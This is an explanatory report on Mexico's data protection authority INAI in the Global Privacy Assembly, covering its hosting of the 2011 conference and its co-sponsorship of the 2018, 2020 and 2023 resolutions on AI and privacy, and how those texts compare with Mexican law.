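# Mexico's INAI in the Global Privacy Assembly and its support for international AI privacy resolutions

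## What is the Global Privacy Assembly, and how did Mexico come to host it in 2011?

The Global Privacy Assembly is the worldwide forum of data protection authorities, the public bodies that supervise how organisations handle personal data. Its more than 130 members meet every year to compare experience and adopt joint positions, several of which now concern artificial intelligence. Until 2019 the forum was called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners ("the conference"). Mexico's federal authority joined in 2010 as the Federal Institute for Access to Information and Data Protection (IFAI) and later became the National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI). It hosted the annual meeting in 2011 and again, online, in 2021, and it co-sponsored AI texts in 2018, 2020 and 2023. Mexico abolished INAI in March 2025.

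The commissioners first met in Bonn in 1979 and for two decades met mostly in European cities. They began to act as a formal body only after 2000. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *History of the Assembly*, they set up an accreditation process in 2001, admitted the first 51 authorities under it in 2002, and passed their first five resolutions under the new procedures in 2003.

### How the assembly works

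The assembly has no legal status. The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Rules and Procedures* (2011) states that there is "no compelling need in the short-term" to give it one, and the Global Privacy Assembly's *Rules and Procedures* (2024) repeats the sentence.

Members elect the Executive Committee, create working groups, admit new members and vote on resolutions in the closed session of the annual meeting, which only accredited members and observers may attend. They aim for consensus, but if they can't reach it, a majority of the votes cast decides, not counting abstentions. Each country has one vote, however many of its authorities are members. The conference's list of *Accredited Members* had three Mexican entries by 2018 (the federal institute and two local ones), but Mexico still had one vote, which would normally fall to the national authority.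 The host may add an open meeting for governments, companies, academics and campaigners, which draws most of the press but produces no resolutions.

The Executive Committee runs the assembly between meetings. In 2011 it had five seats. The closed session elected three members to two-year terms, and the last host and the next host held the other two seats. The committee now has seven seats, five of them elected.

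An authority or working group sponsors a resolution by submitting a draft. The sponsor must find other authorities to co-sponsor the text before adoption. Co-sponsors should come from different regions and legal traditions as far as possible. The 2011 rules required three co-sponsors and one month's notice before the closed session. Members have since raised the requirements to four co-sponsors and eight weeks' notice, which leaves time for amendments. The closed session then debates the draft and votes on it.

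Adopted resolutions are not binding. The members are regulators whose powers come from their own national laws, and adopting a resolution does not expand those powers. One of the Executive Committee's listed functions is to "ensure the application" of resolutions, but it cannot compel members to comply. The current rules allow penalties for authorities that fail to pay membership fees, but not for ignoring a resolution. Since 2018 the rules have encouraged, but not required, members to tell the secretariat what they have done at home in response to resolutions.

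Resolutions can signal where regulators are heading. Gasztonyi, writing for the law firm Covington & Burling about two texts from the 2014 meeting, called them "not, of course, binding" but a relevant indicator of the direction of privacy policy. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, goes further on its page *Global Privacy Assembly*, saying that the assembly's documents influence national legislators, though it doesn't name a law that changed because of one.

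### Who may join

Members adopted the five current accreditation criteria in Jerusalem in 2010, in the conference's *Resolution on the improvement of the conference's organisational set up*, and kept them in the 2011 rules. An applicant must be a public entity created by an appropriate legal instrument, and supervising data protection or privacy law must be one of its principal mandates. That law must be compatible with the main international instruments in the field. The applicant must also have an appropriate range of legal powers and "appropriate autonomy and independence".

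The independence criterion has caused the most visible trouble, partly because the rules don't define "appropriate". The United States had long wanted a seat, but the conference turned down its application in Madrid in 2009. A year later in Jerusalem, the members decided that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had the authority and independence to qualify. *Live Coverage from Jerusalem*, a report by the law firm Hunton & Williams, pointed out that, oddly, the criterion meant the FTC would now speak for the country instead of the Departments of Commerce and State, which usually represent it abroad.

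The criterion still has some effect. In September 2025 the Executive Committee recommended the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority for membership, but members in the closed session questioned its independence. According to a note in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Accreditation Resolution* (2025), they gave the Saudi body until the end of the year to submit better documents and explain changes to its board. Morocco's authority objected to the delay. No member objected to the committee's updated recommendation the following spring, and the Saudi authority became a member on 9 April 2026, after a delay of about half a year.

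Any three members may also ask the Executive Committee to review an authority that may no longer meet the membership criteria, and an authority that believes it no longer meets them must report this itself. Bodies that don't meet the criteria can apply to be observers if they work on data protection, as can international organisations in the field. Observers may attend the closed session, but only accredited members vote on resolutions.

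### IFAI's quick rise

IFAI became known for helping people in Mexico obtain government information, rather than for protecting privacy. *Reconocen ONU y OEA labor de Ifai en materia de transparencia* (Velasco, 2011) reported that, even in October 2011, rapporteurs from the United Nations and the Organization of American States praised the institute for its record on transparency. Its powers over privately held data came from the *Federal Law on Protection of Personal Data Held by Private Parties* (2010), published in Mexico's Official Gazette on 5 July 2010.

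By the end of September 2010, Mexico had been unanimously elected to head the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, with IFAI's president, Jacqueline Peschard, as its representative. The network joined Spain, Portugal and Andorra with 19 Latin American countries, according to Hunton & Williams' *Mexico Elected to Lead the Ibero-American Data Protection Network* (2010). In October the conference met in Jerusalem, where it accredited IFAI and accepted its offer to host the next meeting. The members' *Administrative Resolutions* (2010) give no reasons. Their choice of host for their main event is striking, since they had only just admitted IFAI and its data protection law was less than four months old.

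Hosting gave IFAI influence over the conference's procedures. To draft new rules, the Jerusalem meeting had set up an interim Executive Committee of the next host and the hosts of the previous four conferences. IFAI therefore sat on the committee with Canada, France, Germany, Israel and Spain as it prepared the 2011 rules. Canada's commissioner, Jennifer Stoddart, chaired it.

### The closed session of 1 November 2011

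The regulators met at Mexico's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the afternoon of 1 November, with Peschard chairing. IFAI's *Notes* (2011), which serve as the minutes, record who spoke and in what order, but little of what they said. Spain presented the new accreditations, Canada presented the rules, and the members then took up three draft resolutions.

New Zealand's commissioner, Marie Shroff, introduced the first resolution. The *Resolution on Data Protection and Major Natural Disasters* (2011) encouraged authorities to check whether their privacy laws were flexible enough for an emergency, when rescuers and families need information about the missing. It also asked governments to keep any special measures proportionate and to end them once the disaster no longer justified them.

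The United Kingdom and Canada proposed the second, the *Resolution on Privacy Enforcement Co-ordination at the International Level* (2011). Several authorities had been investigating the same companies and breaches at the same time. The conference urged them to use their existing networks and created a temporary working group to devise ways of sharing information about investigations. The group had a year to report back on concrete actions. This deadline made the resolution firmer than most, though the rest of it mostly uses words like "urge" and "encourage".

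The third and most technical resolution concerned Internet Protocol version 6 (IPv6), the system of internet addresses designed to replace an older one that was running out of numbers. If a device keeps the same address permanently, others can use it to track the device. Germany's commissioner, Peter Schaar, therefore proposed the *Resolution on The Use of Unique Identifiers* (2011), in which the conference recommended that providers and manufacturers offer changeable addresses by default. Schaar called the decision unanimous and a strong message to industry, according to *Internationale Konferenz in Mexiko* (2011) on the German news site datensicherheit.de.

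Mexico had a small part in these three texts. Its institute co-sponsored the IPv6 resolution but does not appear among the backers of the other two.

The session also installed the new Executive Committee, made up of the Netherlands, the United States, Australia, Mexico as outgoing host and Uruguay as the next host. IFAI got its seat by hosting, not by election. The committee first met two days later, and its *Decisions* (2011) provisionally assigned Mexico to lead any update of the rules "when necessary". The FTC, admitted only the year before, took charge of accreditation.

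The last item on the agenda was the Mexico City Declaration, which is good evidence of what IFAI wanted but weak evidence of what the membership agreed to. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported that the declaration revealed the intentions of the world's data protection authorities for the coming year. Yet the minutes record only that someone read it out, and the Global Privacy Assembly's official list, *Adopted Resolutions*, includes only the three resolutions for 2011. The wording of IFAI's *Declaración de la Ciudad de México* (2011) shows that IFAI's own commissioners, as hosts, were urging the conference to act. They ask for help for new authorities, a progress report at the next conference, and more dialogue between authorities, companies and experts that does not compromise the authorities' independence.

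### Big data in the open sessions

The public part of the meeting ran on 2 and 3 November under the title "Privacy: The Global Age". Hunton & Williams' *Centre for Information Policy Leadership Plays Key Role in International Privacy Conference* (2011) puts attendance at about 700. The meeting's main theme was "big data", the collection and analysis of data sets large enough to show patterns that single records would not. IFAI's draft programme (2011) described the challenge as technologies that predict behaviour from observation and analysis. Much of the later argument about AI and privacy starts from the same concern.

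Kenneth Cukier, a correspondent for *The Economist*, gave the opening talk. *'Big Data' Presents New Privacy Risks, Enforcement Challenges for Regulators* (Aplin, 2011) quoted him as suggesting that privacy might now matter less than "ethics, propensity, and free will". Four regulators then discussed whether they would have to change their methods.

Jacob Kohnstamm, who headed the Dutch authority and chaired the European Union's group of national regulators, saw no reason to abandon the basic principles. He wanted an independent privacy impact assessment, a study of the likely effects on people, before anyone used personal data. He told his colleagues to rely mainly on "the stick". Schaar agreed that the principles should stand, and thought that collecting as little data as possible mattered more than ever. Shroff instead wanted authorities to identify the biggest risks and move from a negative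 approach to a positive one, though she also said they would need "sharp teeth and claws". David Vladeck of the FTC doubted that big data was new. He said it had grown, and that more of it was now personal data that is hard to anonymise. He put the burden of protecting it on companies rather than consumers.

The four disagreed, but less than the stick-and-carrot talk suggests, since they all wanted some kind of enforcement. Accounts of the session differ on this. Hunton & Williams (2011) concluded that regulators would move from rules towards risk assessment, which fits Shroff's remarks much better than Kohnstamm's or Schaar's.

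Hunton & Williams was not a neutral observer, because its policy centre, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, was IFAI's principal adviser and helped design the programme. According to the firm's *Mexico Hosts 33rd International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners* (2011), the firm sponsored the event, the centre's president, Martin Abrams, chaired the advisory panel, and Richard Thomas, a former UK Information Commissioner then working for the centre, moderated the big data debate. The centre also used the conference to publish a paper on accountability, the duty to comply with data protection rules and to be able to show it. IFAI's declaration also mentions accountability favourably, alongside self-regulation and privacy certificates. This overlap does not prove that the centre drafted any of the declaration, and accountability was already a common idea among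 regulators.

Other companies were just as visible. The Benton Institute's *Regulators disagree about approach to online-privacy rules* summarises a commentary by the journalist Larry Magid, who noticed sponsors' logos directly behind the podium. One was Google's, and the FTC had settled with Google that year over deceptive privacy practices. On stage, Microsoft's Peter Cullen argued that user consent and data minimisation might no longer be realistic, and that regulators should instead hold companies accountable for unacceptable uses of data. Gus Hosein of the campaign group Privacy International called big data a "ruse" to get regulators to soften their approach.

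European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, made a similar complaint in *33rd International DPA Conference in Mexico City* (2011). Meryem Marzouki, who wrote the article and spoke at the conference, thought the first plenary overstressed the challenge of big data. She reported that many campaigners saw the theme as propaganda for deregulation, because it implied that the old rules must give way if technology makes them unworkable. She answered that privacy is a fundamental right and that technology and business models should adapt to it. This seems a fair criticism of Cullen's position, but it is harder to apply to the commissioners, two of whom said much the same as Marzouki at the conference.

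IFAI had also sponsored a civil society conference, "Privacy is Freedom", on 31 October with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group. EPIC's *Advocates, Academics, and Privacy Officials Gather in Mexico City for Public Voice* put attendance at more than 200 people from 25 countries. According to EDRi's *2011 Public Voice Civil Society Conference* (2011), they began with the two sets of global privacy standards that regulators and campaigners had separately set out in Madrid in 2009, and most felt that governments had done little about either. Alberto Cerda, of the Chilean group Derechos Digitales, said that states had already signed global agreements to enforce intellectual property, while comparable privacy treaties seemed remote.

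## What do the three AI resolutions that INAI co-sponsored ask for?

Other authorities drafted all three AI resolutions that INAI co-sponsored. Eight authorities backed all three: those of Argentina, Canada, Germany, Hong Kong, Italy, Mexico and the United Kingdom, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the European Union's institutions. All but Argentina, Canada and Mexico led at least one.

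The three resolutions became more specific over time, moving from broad principles to rules about training data. To compare them, suppose a lender copies personal data from public web pages ("scraping"), trains a chatbot on it, and has the chatbot interview loan applicants and reject some of them. Like all the forum's resolutions, these three don't bind the lender.

### The 2018 declaration

The commissioners first discussed AI and robotics in Marrakesh in 2016. In Brussels on 23 October 2018, the conference (ICDPPC) adopted the *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence*, the first text on the Global Privacy Assembly's official list with "artificial intelligence" in its title. France's CNIL, Italy's Garante and the EDPS wrote the declaration, and 14 authorities co-sponsored it. Eight of the 14 were European, and only INAI and Argentina's authority were from Latin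 America.

The declaration has six principles, each with a list of ways to carry it out. Under the first, fairness, organisations should use data only in ways compatible with the reason they collected it. They should also consider what people would reasonably expect and how the use could affect groups and society. The commissioners recognised that some uses of AI need limits, but did not specify which.

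The accountability principle calls for audits, continuous monitoring and impact assessments, with responsibility shared among everyone involved. The transparency principle calls for organisations to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and to give adequate information about its purpose and effects. The fourth principle, "ethics by design", means building in privacy protection from the start and documenting the expected effects on people at the beginning of a project and as it develops.

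The fifth principle, on individual rights, matters most to anyone the chatbot turns down. It covers the rights to see one's data, to object to its use and to have it erased, and, "where applicable", a right not to be subject to a significant decision made only by a machine. Where that last right doesn't apply, people should at least be able to challenge the decision. In the final principle, on bias, the commissioners called for research into ways of finding and reducing it, for guidance, and for reasonable steps to keep the data behind automated decisions accurate and up to date.

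The lender would have trouble with fairness, since people who posted on a hobby forum did not expect a bank to train a loan-screening system on their words. Under the declaration, it should also tell applicants that they are talking to a machine and give those it rejects a way to contest the result. But the commissioners phrased much of the detail as things to promote, foster or invest in. The lender could set up an ethics committee, pay for some research on bias and claim to be following the declaration, and it would be hard to prove otherwise. The declaration does not specifically address scraping.

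The commissioners also called for common international principles for governing AI, because the technology crosses borders. They wanted to take part in this effort alongside competition and consumer regulators, but did not propose a treaty or name a body to lead it. As their own contribution, they set up the permanent Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence ("the AI working group") to promote the principles and write guidance.

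According to ICDPPC's *Report on 2019 Activities / 2019-2021 Forward Looking Plan* (2019), 19 members and observers had joined the group or shown interest within a year, and the French, EU and Hong Kong authorities co-chaired it. Canada and Hong Kong were to draft a statement on accountability, which led to the 2020 resolution. The plan does not list INAI as responsible for any of its ten actions.

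### What the critics wanted

The conference opened the declaration to public comment until February 2019 and received 17 submissions. Eight came from companies or trade associations, including Google, the insurer AIG and the European Banking Federation. Hong Kong's authority, which summarised the responses, advised readers to keep that proportion in mind. All the respondents supported the six principles in general terms, but the principles were so broad that supporting them committed respondents to little.

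One critic was the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's policy centre, which had advised IFAI on the 2011 conference. The centre asked for changes to all six principles, and the summary in the ICDPPC report shows that the requested changes were substantial. The firm's *CIPL Submits Comments to ICDPPC Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection* (2019) is polite, however, and stresses how much the centre agreed with.

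Some of the changes would have let developers use more data. The centre wanted organisations to be able to reuse data for new, beneficial purposes that did not undermine or conflict with the original one. It also argued that developers need access to sensitive data, such as race, gender and health, to avoid discrimination. Other changes would have reduced companies' duties. Nobody can practically explain how some complex systems reach a result, so the centre wanted human review and redress to count as alternatives to a full explanation. It also wanted safeguards and individual rights to be proportionate to the risks and benefits, and authorities to encourage accountability through incentives such as certification.

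The argument about sensitive data is partly right. A lender can't check whether its chatbot rejects more women than men without knowing which applicants are women. But it needs that information only for testing, which hardly justifies collecting everything. The working group seems to have shared this concern, because it planned a study, led by Italy, of the risk that companies would use "eliminating" bias to justify collecting as much personal data as possible.

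Al Sur, a coalition of Latin American digital rights groups, took nearly the opposite view. According to the official summary, eight organisations were behind the coalition's submission, but Al Sur's *Public consultation* lists nine, including Mexico's Red en Defensa de los Derechos Digitales (R3D). They found "ethics by design" too vague and feared that it would come to reflect the values of the dominant cultures in richer countries. They preferred international human rights law, which states have already agreed to.

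Al Sur's examples were government systems that predicted crime in Uruguay, predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta, and scored children's risk of social vulnerability in Chile. It therefore wanted explicit duties for states that buy or build AI, and explicit recognition of vulnerable groups. It was also sceptical of consent, arguing that it is unfair to make individuals responsible for understanding the risks if even developers can't foresee what a system will do with data. It wanted organisations to have the same duties whether or not someone has consented. It also asked for independent authorities with adequate budgets and trained staff, and for special controls on the few companies that dominate the market.

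In June 2019 three of the authorities met campaigners and researchers at a round table in Tunis. Several participants asked regulators to concentrate on enforcing the laws they already had.

### The 2020 resolution

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) turned one of the declaration's principles into a checklist. The authorities of Hong Kong, Colombia, Germany and the United Kingdom were the main sponsors, and 13 others, including INAI, co-sponsored it. Another copy of the resolution, on the Polish authority's website, leaves out Australia but includes INAI. Hong Kong's commissioner, Ada Chung, presented the draft on 15 October 2020, and the members adopted it by consensus, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's record of the closed session (2021).

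The checklist has 12 measures for organisations that develop or use AI. Before using a system, an organisation should assess its possible impact on human rights and test it for accuracy, reliability, security and bias. It should keep records of this work and disclose the results of the assessment. It should also disclose that it uses AI, what data the system uses and the logic involved.

Three of the measures are for people affected by a decision. The organisation should identify a human who is accountable for the system and can start a review. On request, it should explain an automated decision in clear language and have a human intervene in it. The remaining four measures concern continuing oversight. Humans should monitor the system's performance, staff or others should have a way to report problems, the system should be open to audit, and the organisation should discuss wider social and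 economic effects with outside groups.

This is much more useful to the lender's compliance staff than the declaration. It would take them through the whole life of the chatbot, and an applicant could point to specific steps that the lender had skipped. The opening line is weak, though, because the members only "urge" organisations "to consider implementing" the measures. The lender could consider all 12, reject them as too expensive, and still have done what the members asked there. In the next paragraph, which is a little firmer, the members drop "consider" and urge organisations to put in place measures appropriate to the risk to human rights, but the lender can still decide which measures those are.

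The AI working group based the checklist on a survey of the assembly's members in May and June 2020. The 38 responses came from a minority of the membership, possibly the members most interested in AI. Of the respondents, 68% had no law or guidance specifically on accountability in the use of AI, and the same share thought changing the law was the most important thing governments could do.

The survey proposed 14 measures, and most respondents rated 13 of them important or very important. The exception was making directors or officers personally liable when an AI system fails, which only about half supported. But respondents largely considered organisations ready for only four of the measures: cooperating with an investigation (79%), accepting liability for failures (55%), disclosing the use of AI (53%) and keeping records (50%).

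The final checklist leaves out personal liability for directors, as one would expect from the survey results. It also leaves out liability for the organisation itself, even though most respondents thought it important and over half thought organisations were ready for it. This may be because liability is something legislators impose, not a measure a company adopts. The members did encourage governments to consider clarifying the law on accountability, but didn't mention liability there.

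The "ethical impact" assessments in the survey also became human rights impact assessments in the resolution, the framework Al Sur had preferred. The final text includes measures proportionate to risk and support for certification, both of which the Centre for Information Policy Leadership had requested. Human intervention on request is close to a proposal from the European Banking Federation, which wanted the declaration to permit automated decisions as long as people could ask for a human review. There is no direct evidence that the submissions caused any of these changes, and most of the ideas were already common in data protection.

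### The 2023 resolution on generative AI

The EDPS was the only sponsor of the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023). France's authority helped draft it, according to CNIL's *45th Global Privacy Assembly* (2023). The 19 co-sponsors included INAI, the authorities of Japan and South Korea, and the Council of Europe, an international organisation rather than a regulator. Members adopted the resolution in Bermuda on 20 October 2023, at the same meeting as a separate one on AI in employment.

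Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content, as the lender's chatbot does. The members worried that companies were releasing these systems without enough assessment and feeding them personal data from public sources without legal authority. They set out nine principles, mostly established data protection rules, for those who develop, provide or deploy generative AI. The lender builds and uses its chatbot, so it can't leave these duties to a supplier. The wording is firmer than in 2020, and many sentences use "must" or "shall".

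The first principle is that a system must have a lawful basis for processing "even when personal data is publicly accessible", so the lender needs one for data it scrapes from the open web. From the outset it must identify a basis for collecting the data, for training and testing on it, for the chatbot's conversations with applicants and for what the chatbot writes. However, this last duty applies only "where required under relevant legislation", so in a country whose privacy law exempts public data the lender might still be free to scrape. Members took up the subject again in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025).

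Under the second principle, the lender needs a specific and legitimate purpose for using data, and may not use it in ways incompatible with that purpose or beyond people's reasonable expectations. The members kept to the strict approach here, which the Centre for Information Policy Leadership had wanted them to relax. They added that nobody may develop or operate generative AI with "considerable potential" for unfair or discriminatory treatment, and stressed this especially for systems that help make decisions about individuals. This is the closest any of the three texts comes to a ban, and it could clearly apply to a chatbot that turns down loan applicants.

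Data minimisation, the third principle, contains the most demanding rule for developers. They may train on personal data only if the system's purpose requires it and they have first done an impact assessment. The earlier texts also called for assessments but did not make training conditional on one. The lender would have to ask whether a chatbot that screens loans needs strangers' forum posts, and it probably does not. The same principle has a softer clause on saving energy, partly by using less data. In 2019, some members of the AI working group had doubted whether environmental harm was a matter for privacy regulators.

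Under the fourth principle, accuracy, the lender must filter false or misleading information out of its data and must not make unsupported claims about the chatbot's accuracy. It should also record where its training data came from. Under the fifth principle, transparency, the lender must tell applicants that a chatbot helps decide their case, and explain how, when and why it used personal data in training. It should document its data sets, including their sources, the legal authority and licences for using them, and any filtering.

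Security, the sixth principle, requires protection against attacks particular to these systems, such as instructions hidden in material the chatbot reads or attempts to extract personal data from the model. The seventh, privacy by design and by default, extends impact assessment to every stage of a system's life, and any major change to its functions counts as a new stage. The members used "should" for these later assessments, so the lender must assess the chatbot before training it but is only encouraged to repeat the assessment.

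The eighth principle covers the rights of the people whose data the system uses. They must be able to learn how the lender collects and uses their data. They must also be able to see, correct or erase the data, and to avoid significant automated decisions, but only where the law provides for these rights. The principle does not include the explanation on request that the members recommended in 2020. The 2023 text also does not repeat their earlier requests for channels to report problems and for disclosure of the results of impact assessments.

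Under the ninth principle, accountability, the lender must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the law. It should do this by giving regulators technical documentation on how the model works and what data went into it, and it should let external auditors assess the model and test its output for errors and bias. These checks are the most likely to catch a lender that is hiding something, but the resolution only recommends them. The lender could refuse an outside audit and withhold the list of websites it scraped without breaching any "must" in the resolution, although a regulator might still have the power under national law to demand both.

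Al Sur would have found some progress in the 2023 text. It mentions the particular risks to vulnerable groups and children, and its rules on training data apply whether or not people have consented. But neither the 2020 nor the 2023 resolution includes Al Sur's more political demands. They set no separate duties for governments that use AI and don't call for better-funded, more independent authorities. The declaration mentioned the concentration of the AI market as a risk, but the later texts do not.

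In 2023 the members also committed themselves to enforcing existing data protection law against generative AI, working together, and sharing developments in their countries through the AI working group. They called on one another to coordinate enforcement, and said they would consider an interim report for the 2024 assembly and further texts for 2025. The promise to enforce the law should worry the lender most, because a regulator can act on its own country's law however the resolution is worded.

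Progress on auditing has been slower. Two years after members called for external audits, the AI working group still had no authority to lead its planned work on "AI auditing capabilities and experience", according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *AIWG Annual Report 2025* (2025).

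## Did INAI help shape these positions, and did it apply them in Mexico?

INAI's co-sponsorship of the three resolutions shows that it supported them, but not that it helped write them. Drafting work in the AI working group, or INAI statements and guidance that used the texts, would be stronger evidence. The working group's reports contain little about INAI. INAI published AI guidance for Mexican organisations, but the clearest link to an assembly text is in a regional document that the Ibero-American authorities approved together.

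### In the working group

INAI was a member of the AI working group. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the group's July report, lists 38 member authorities, four of them Mexican. The group was then preparing the resolutions on generative AI and on AI in employment. The report credits the British, German and Italian authorities with the survey behind the employment text, but mentions no specific contribution by INAI. It doesn't say who was drafting the generative AI text, so INAI may have commented on it, but there is no evidence that it did.

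The next report, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes a project to which INAI may have contributed. Canada's authority was leading work to define "meaningful human review" of automated decisions, including the skills and information a reviewer needs, with support from Italy's authority and "the Mexican DPA" (data protection authority). This was most likely INAI, the national body, but the report doesn't name it, and three local Mexican authorities also belonged to the group. The report gives no results from the project, and Mexico abolished INAI five months later.

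Many other members did little too. The group wanted one authority to lead a report on members' generative AI work and five more to contribute. It couldn't find enough authorities with the resources, so it sent out a survey instead. Sixteen members replied, and only a few had done any specific work on generative AI.

### What the commissioners said

In April 2022, while INAI chaired the assembly, INAI's president, Blanca Lilia Ibarra Cadena, argued in her article *The Right to Privacy and Personal Data* that protecting privacy depends on a "virtuous triangle" of obeying the law, acting ethically and self-regulation. For legal compliance, she stressed privacy by design, especially for AI, big data and virtual reality, and impact assessments to document it. For ethics, she recommended codes, committees, compliance officers and anonymous complaint channels. Self-regulation meant certification,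 security standards and other measures that the law doesn't require.

Much of this overlaps with the resolutions. The 2018 declaration also called for privacy by design, and the 2020 checklist included a way to report problems. But Ibarra Cadena took privacy by design from Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, and impact assessments from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law.

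She also gave companies' voluntary efforts a larger role than the assembly's members did in their firmer 2023 text. This is a little odd, because she conceded that neither legislation nor self-regulation seemed to have made organisations respect privacy. She did want penalties for companies that break the law and stronger public bodies to supervise them. She defended self-regulation mainly by arguing that ethical companies earn users' trust and do better in the long run, but she gave no figures to support this.

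INAI's other commissioners wrote about AI in more general terms. *Memory Book* (Acuña Llamas and Román Vergara, 2022) collected contributions to the 2021 assembly, which the two had coordinated for INAI. In the foreword, all five commissioners called the ethical management of data "imperative" and asked for strong regulation that protects human rights and fits the best international standards. They wanted people to decide what happens to their data, and noted that companies increasingly treat it as raw material.

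Josefina Román Vergara introduced the keynote speech on AI. She wrote that people should use technology and not the other way round, and that its use needs standards of ethical responsibility. Her questions for discussion included how important impact assessments for algorithms are and which problems data protection law doesn't yet cover. The 2020 resolution, which INAI had co-sponsored a year earlier, offered an answer to the first question. Her task was to introduce a speaker rather than set policy, but she didn't cite the 2018 or 2020 text, even though this was an obvious occasion to do so.

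Francisco Javier Acuña Llamas wanted treaties or agreements between regulators to make data protection compulsory across borders. This went beyond the resolutions, as the 2018 declaration had proposed no treaty. However, he was discussing data protection in general, and his examples were the GDPR and California's privacy law.

### Guidance for the region and for Mexico

On 21 June 2019, eight months after the conference adopted the 2018 declaration, members of the Ibero-American Data Protection Network (Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos) approved two AI documents in Naucalpan, near Mexico City. The more detailed one, *Orientaciones Específicas para el Cumplimiento de los Principios y Derechos* (2019), cites the declaration and its six principles in the introduction. The network also advised organisations to consider people's reasonable expectations and AI's effect on society, both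 of which are part of the declaration's fairness principle.

The guidance is more practical than the declaration. Under the guidance, organisations should tell people that they use automated processing, explain how it may affect them and let them ask for a human to intervene. They should not deceive anyone about whether they are dealing with a person or an AI system. They should constantly monitor a model for bias and produce reports and statistics on the results. They should explain the basics of how the model works and weighs data, but they need not disclose the algorithm.

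The network was more lenient on consent. It accepted tacit consent where national law allows it, meaning that a person who has seen the privacy notice and not objected is treated as having agreed. It called for the person's consent to automated decisions that involve sensitive data, unless local law provides an exception.

INAI contributed to this guidance indirectly. The network based it, principle by principle, on its 2017 data protection standards, and according to a presentation by the Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos, INAI drafted those standards. INAI therefore helped write the framework into which the network fitted the declaration. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the working group's reports, although the influence was on the region rather than the assembly.

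INAI published its own recommendations on AI and personal data for companies and public bodies in May 2022. *Mexico*, an article by the Mexican data protection lawyer Guzmán Rodríguez, describes them in detail. INAI took its definition of AI from the Ibero-American network and its principles from the OECD. It also listed ways to comply with each principle in Mexican data protection law, including consent, purpose and proportionality. *Recommendations for the Processing of Personal Data* (2022), a note by the law firm Basham, gives one example, that the privacy notice should include every purpose for which the AI product uses personal data.

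The most useful part is a long checklist that organisations answer with yes, no or not applicable. The questions include whether the product needs all the personal data it processes, whether anyone regularly checks that the algorithms use accurate and current data, and whether the organisation has done a risk analysis. These questions partly overlap with the assembly's 2020 measures. Yet Guzmán Rodríguez mentions no assembly text among INAI's sources, and finds that the measures for each principle differed little from those for any other use of data. INAI's main message was that existing law already applied to AI.

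That message was useful because a company might assume that a law from 2010 doesn't apply to its chatbot. It is unclear whether anyone acted on it. The OECD's *Recommendations for the Processing of Personal Data*, an entry in its database of national AI policies last updated in February 2024, records no evaluation of INAI's recommendations.

The network moved from guidance towards enforcement on 8 May 2023, when it announced a coordinated action on ChatGPT. According to DataGuidance's *International* (2023), the authorities were worried about the legal basis for using personal data, people's rights over it, transfers to third parties, weak age controls and security. They planned to monitor the service and coordinate their work, and advised users to read the privacy policy before entering personal data.

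The clearest national case comes from Colombia, where the regulator, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (2023), opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had taken the accountability measures that Colombian law requires. It described the investigation as part of the network's coordinated work, which involved 16 authorities. There is no comparable evidence of an INAI investigation. The network acted five months before the assembly adopted its generative AI resolution, so it cannot have been applying that text, although several of the network's concerns reappear in it.

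### Automated decisions in Mexican law

Mexico was slow to respond to the assembly's 2020 call for clearer law on AI accountability. It had a 2010 law for companies and a 2017 law for public bodies, and Guzmán Rodríguez noted when describing the 2022 recommendations that legislators had amended neither. New laws replaced both in March 2025, when the government closed INAI.

The main change for AI concerns the right to object. *Desempaque normativo y principios para la protección de datos en México* (Pietrasanta, 2025), a study for the digital rights group R3D, explains that people could already object to certain automated decisions by public bodies. The new private-sector law gives them the same specific ground for objecting to decisions by companies.

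The right to object applies when automated processing has unwanted legal effects on a person or significantly affects their interests, rights or freedoms. The system must also evaluate or predict, without human intervention, something about the person, such as their work performance, finances, health, reliability or behaviour. A chatbot that rejects loan applicants on its own fits this description well, so a rejected applicant in Mexico now has a clear ground to object.

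The clause may not help the applicant much, because it does not promise an explanation or a human review, both of which the assembly's members recommended in 2020. The lender might also avoid the clause by having an employee approve the chatbot's decisions without reading them, depending on what counts as human intervention. The Canadian-led project in the AI working group was meant to settle that question.

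Pietrasanta accepts that the new ground could count as progress, but has two criticisms. People have to justify their objection, which may put an extra burden on them. They also cannot object if the company needs the processing to meet a legal obligation, so almost any legal mandate could override the right. The second criticism is stronger, because legislators can create new obligations at any time and the person affected can do little about it. Public bodies have even more ways to refuse, because their law keeps a list of 12 grounds, including one for data that the authorities need to preserve the stability of the Mexican state.

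The dates suggest that the new right did not come from the assembly, even though INAI had co-sponsored three resolutions on the subject. The 2017 law for public bodies came a year before the declaration, and in 2025 legislators extended the same rule to companies. There is no evidence that they had the assembly's texts in mind.

The law on impact assessments hardly changed. The Chamber of Deputies' *General Law on the Protection of Personal Data Held by Obligated Subjects* (2025) defines them as documents for public bodies that plan to introduce or change a policy, system or technology involving intensive use of personal data. In 2022, Ibarra Cadena quoted a nearly identical definition from the earlier law. In April of that year, the Supreme Court struck down a planned national register of mobile phone users, which would have held biometric data, and found that the state should have done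 an impact assessment.

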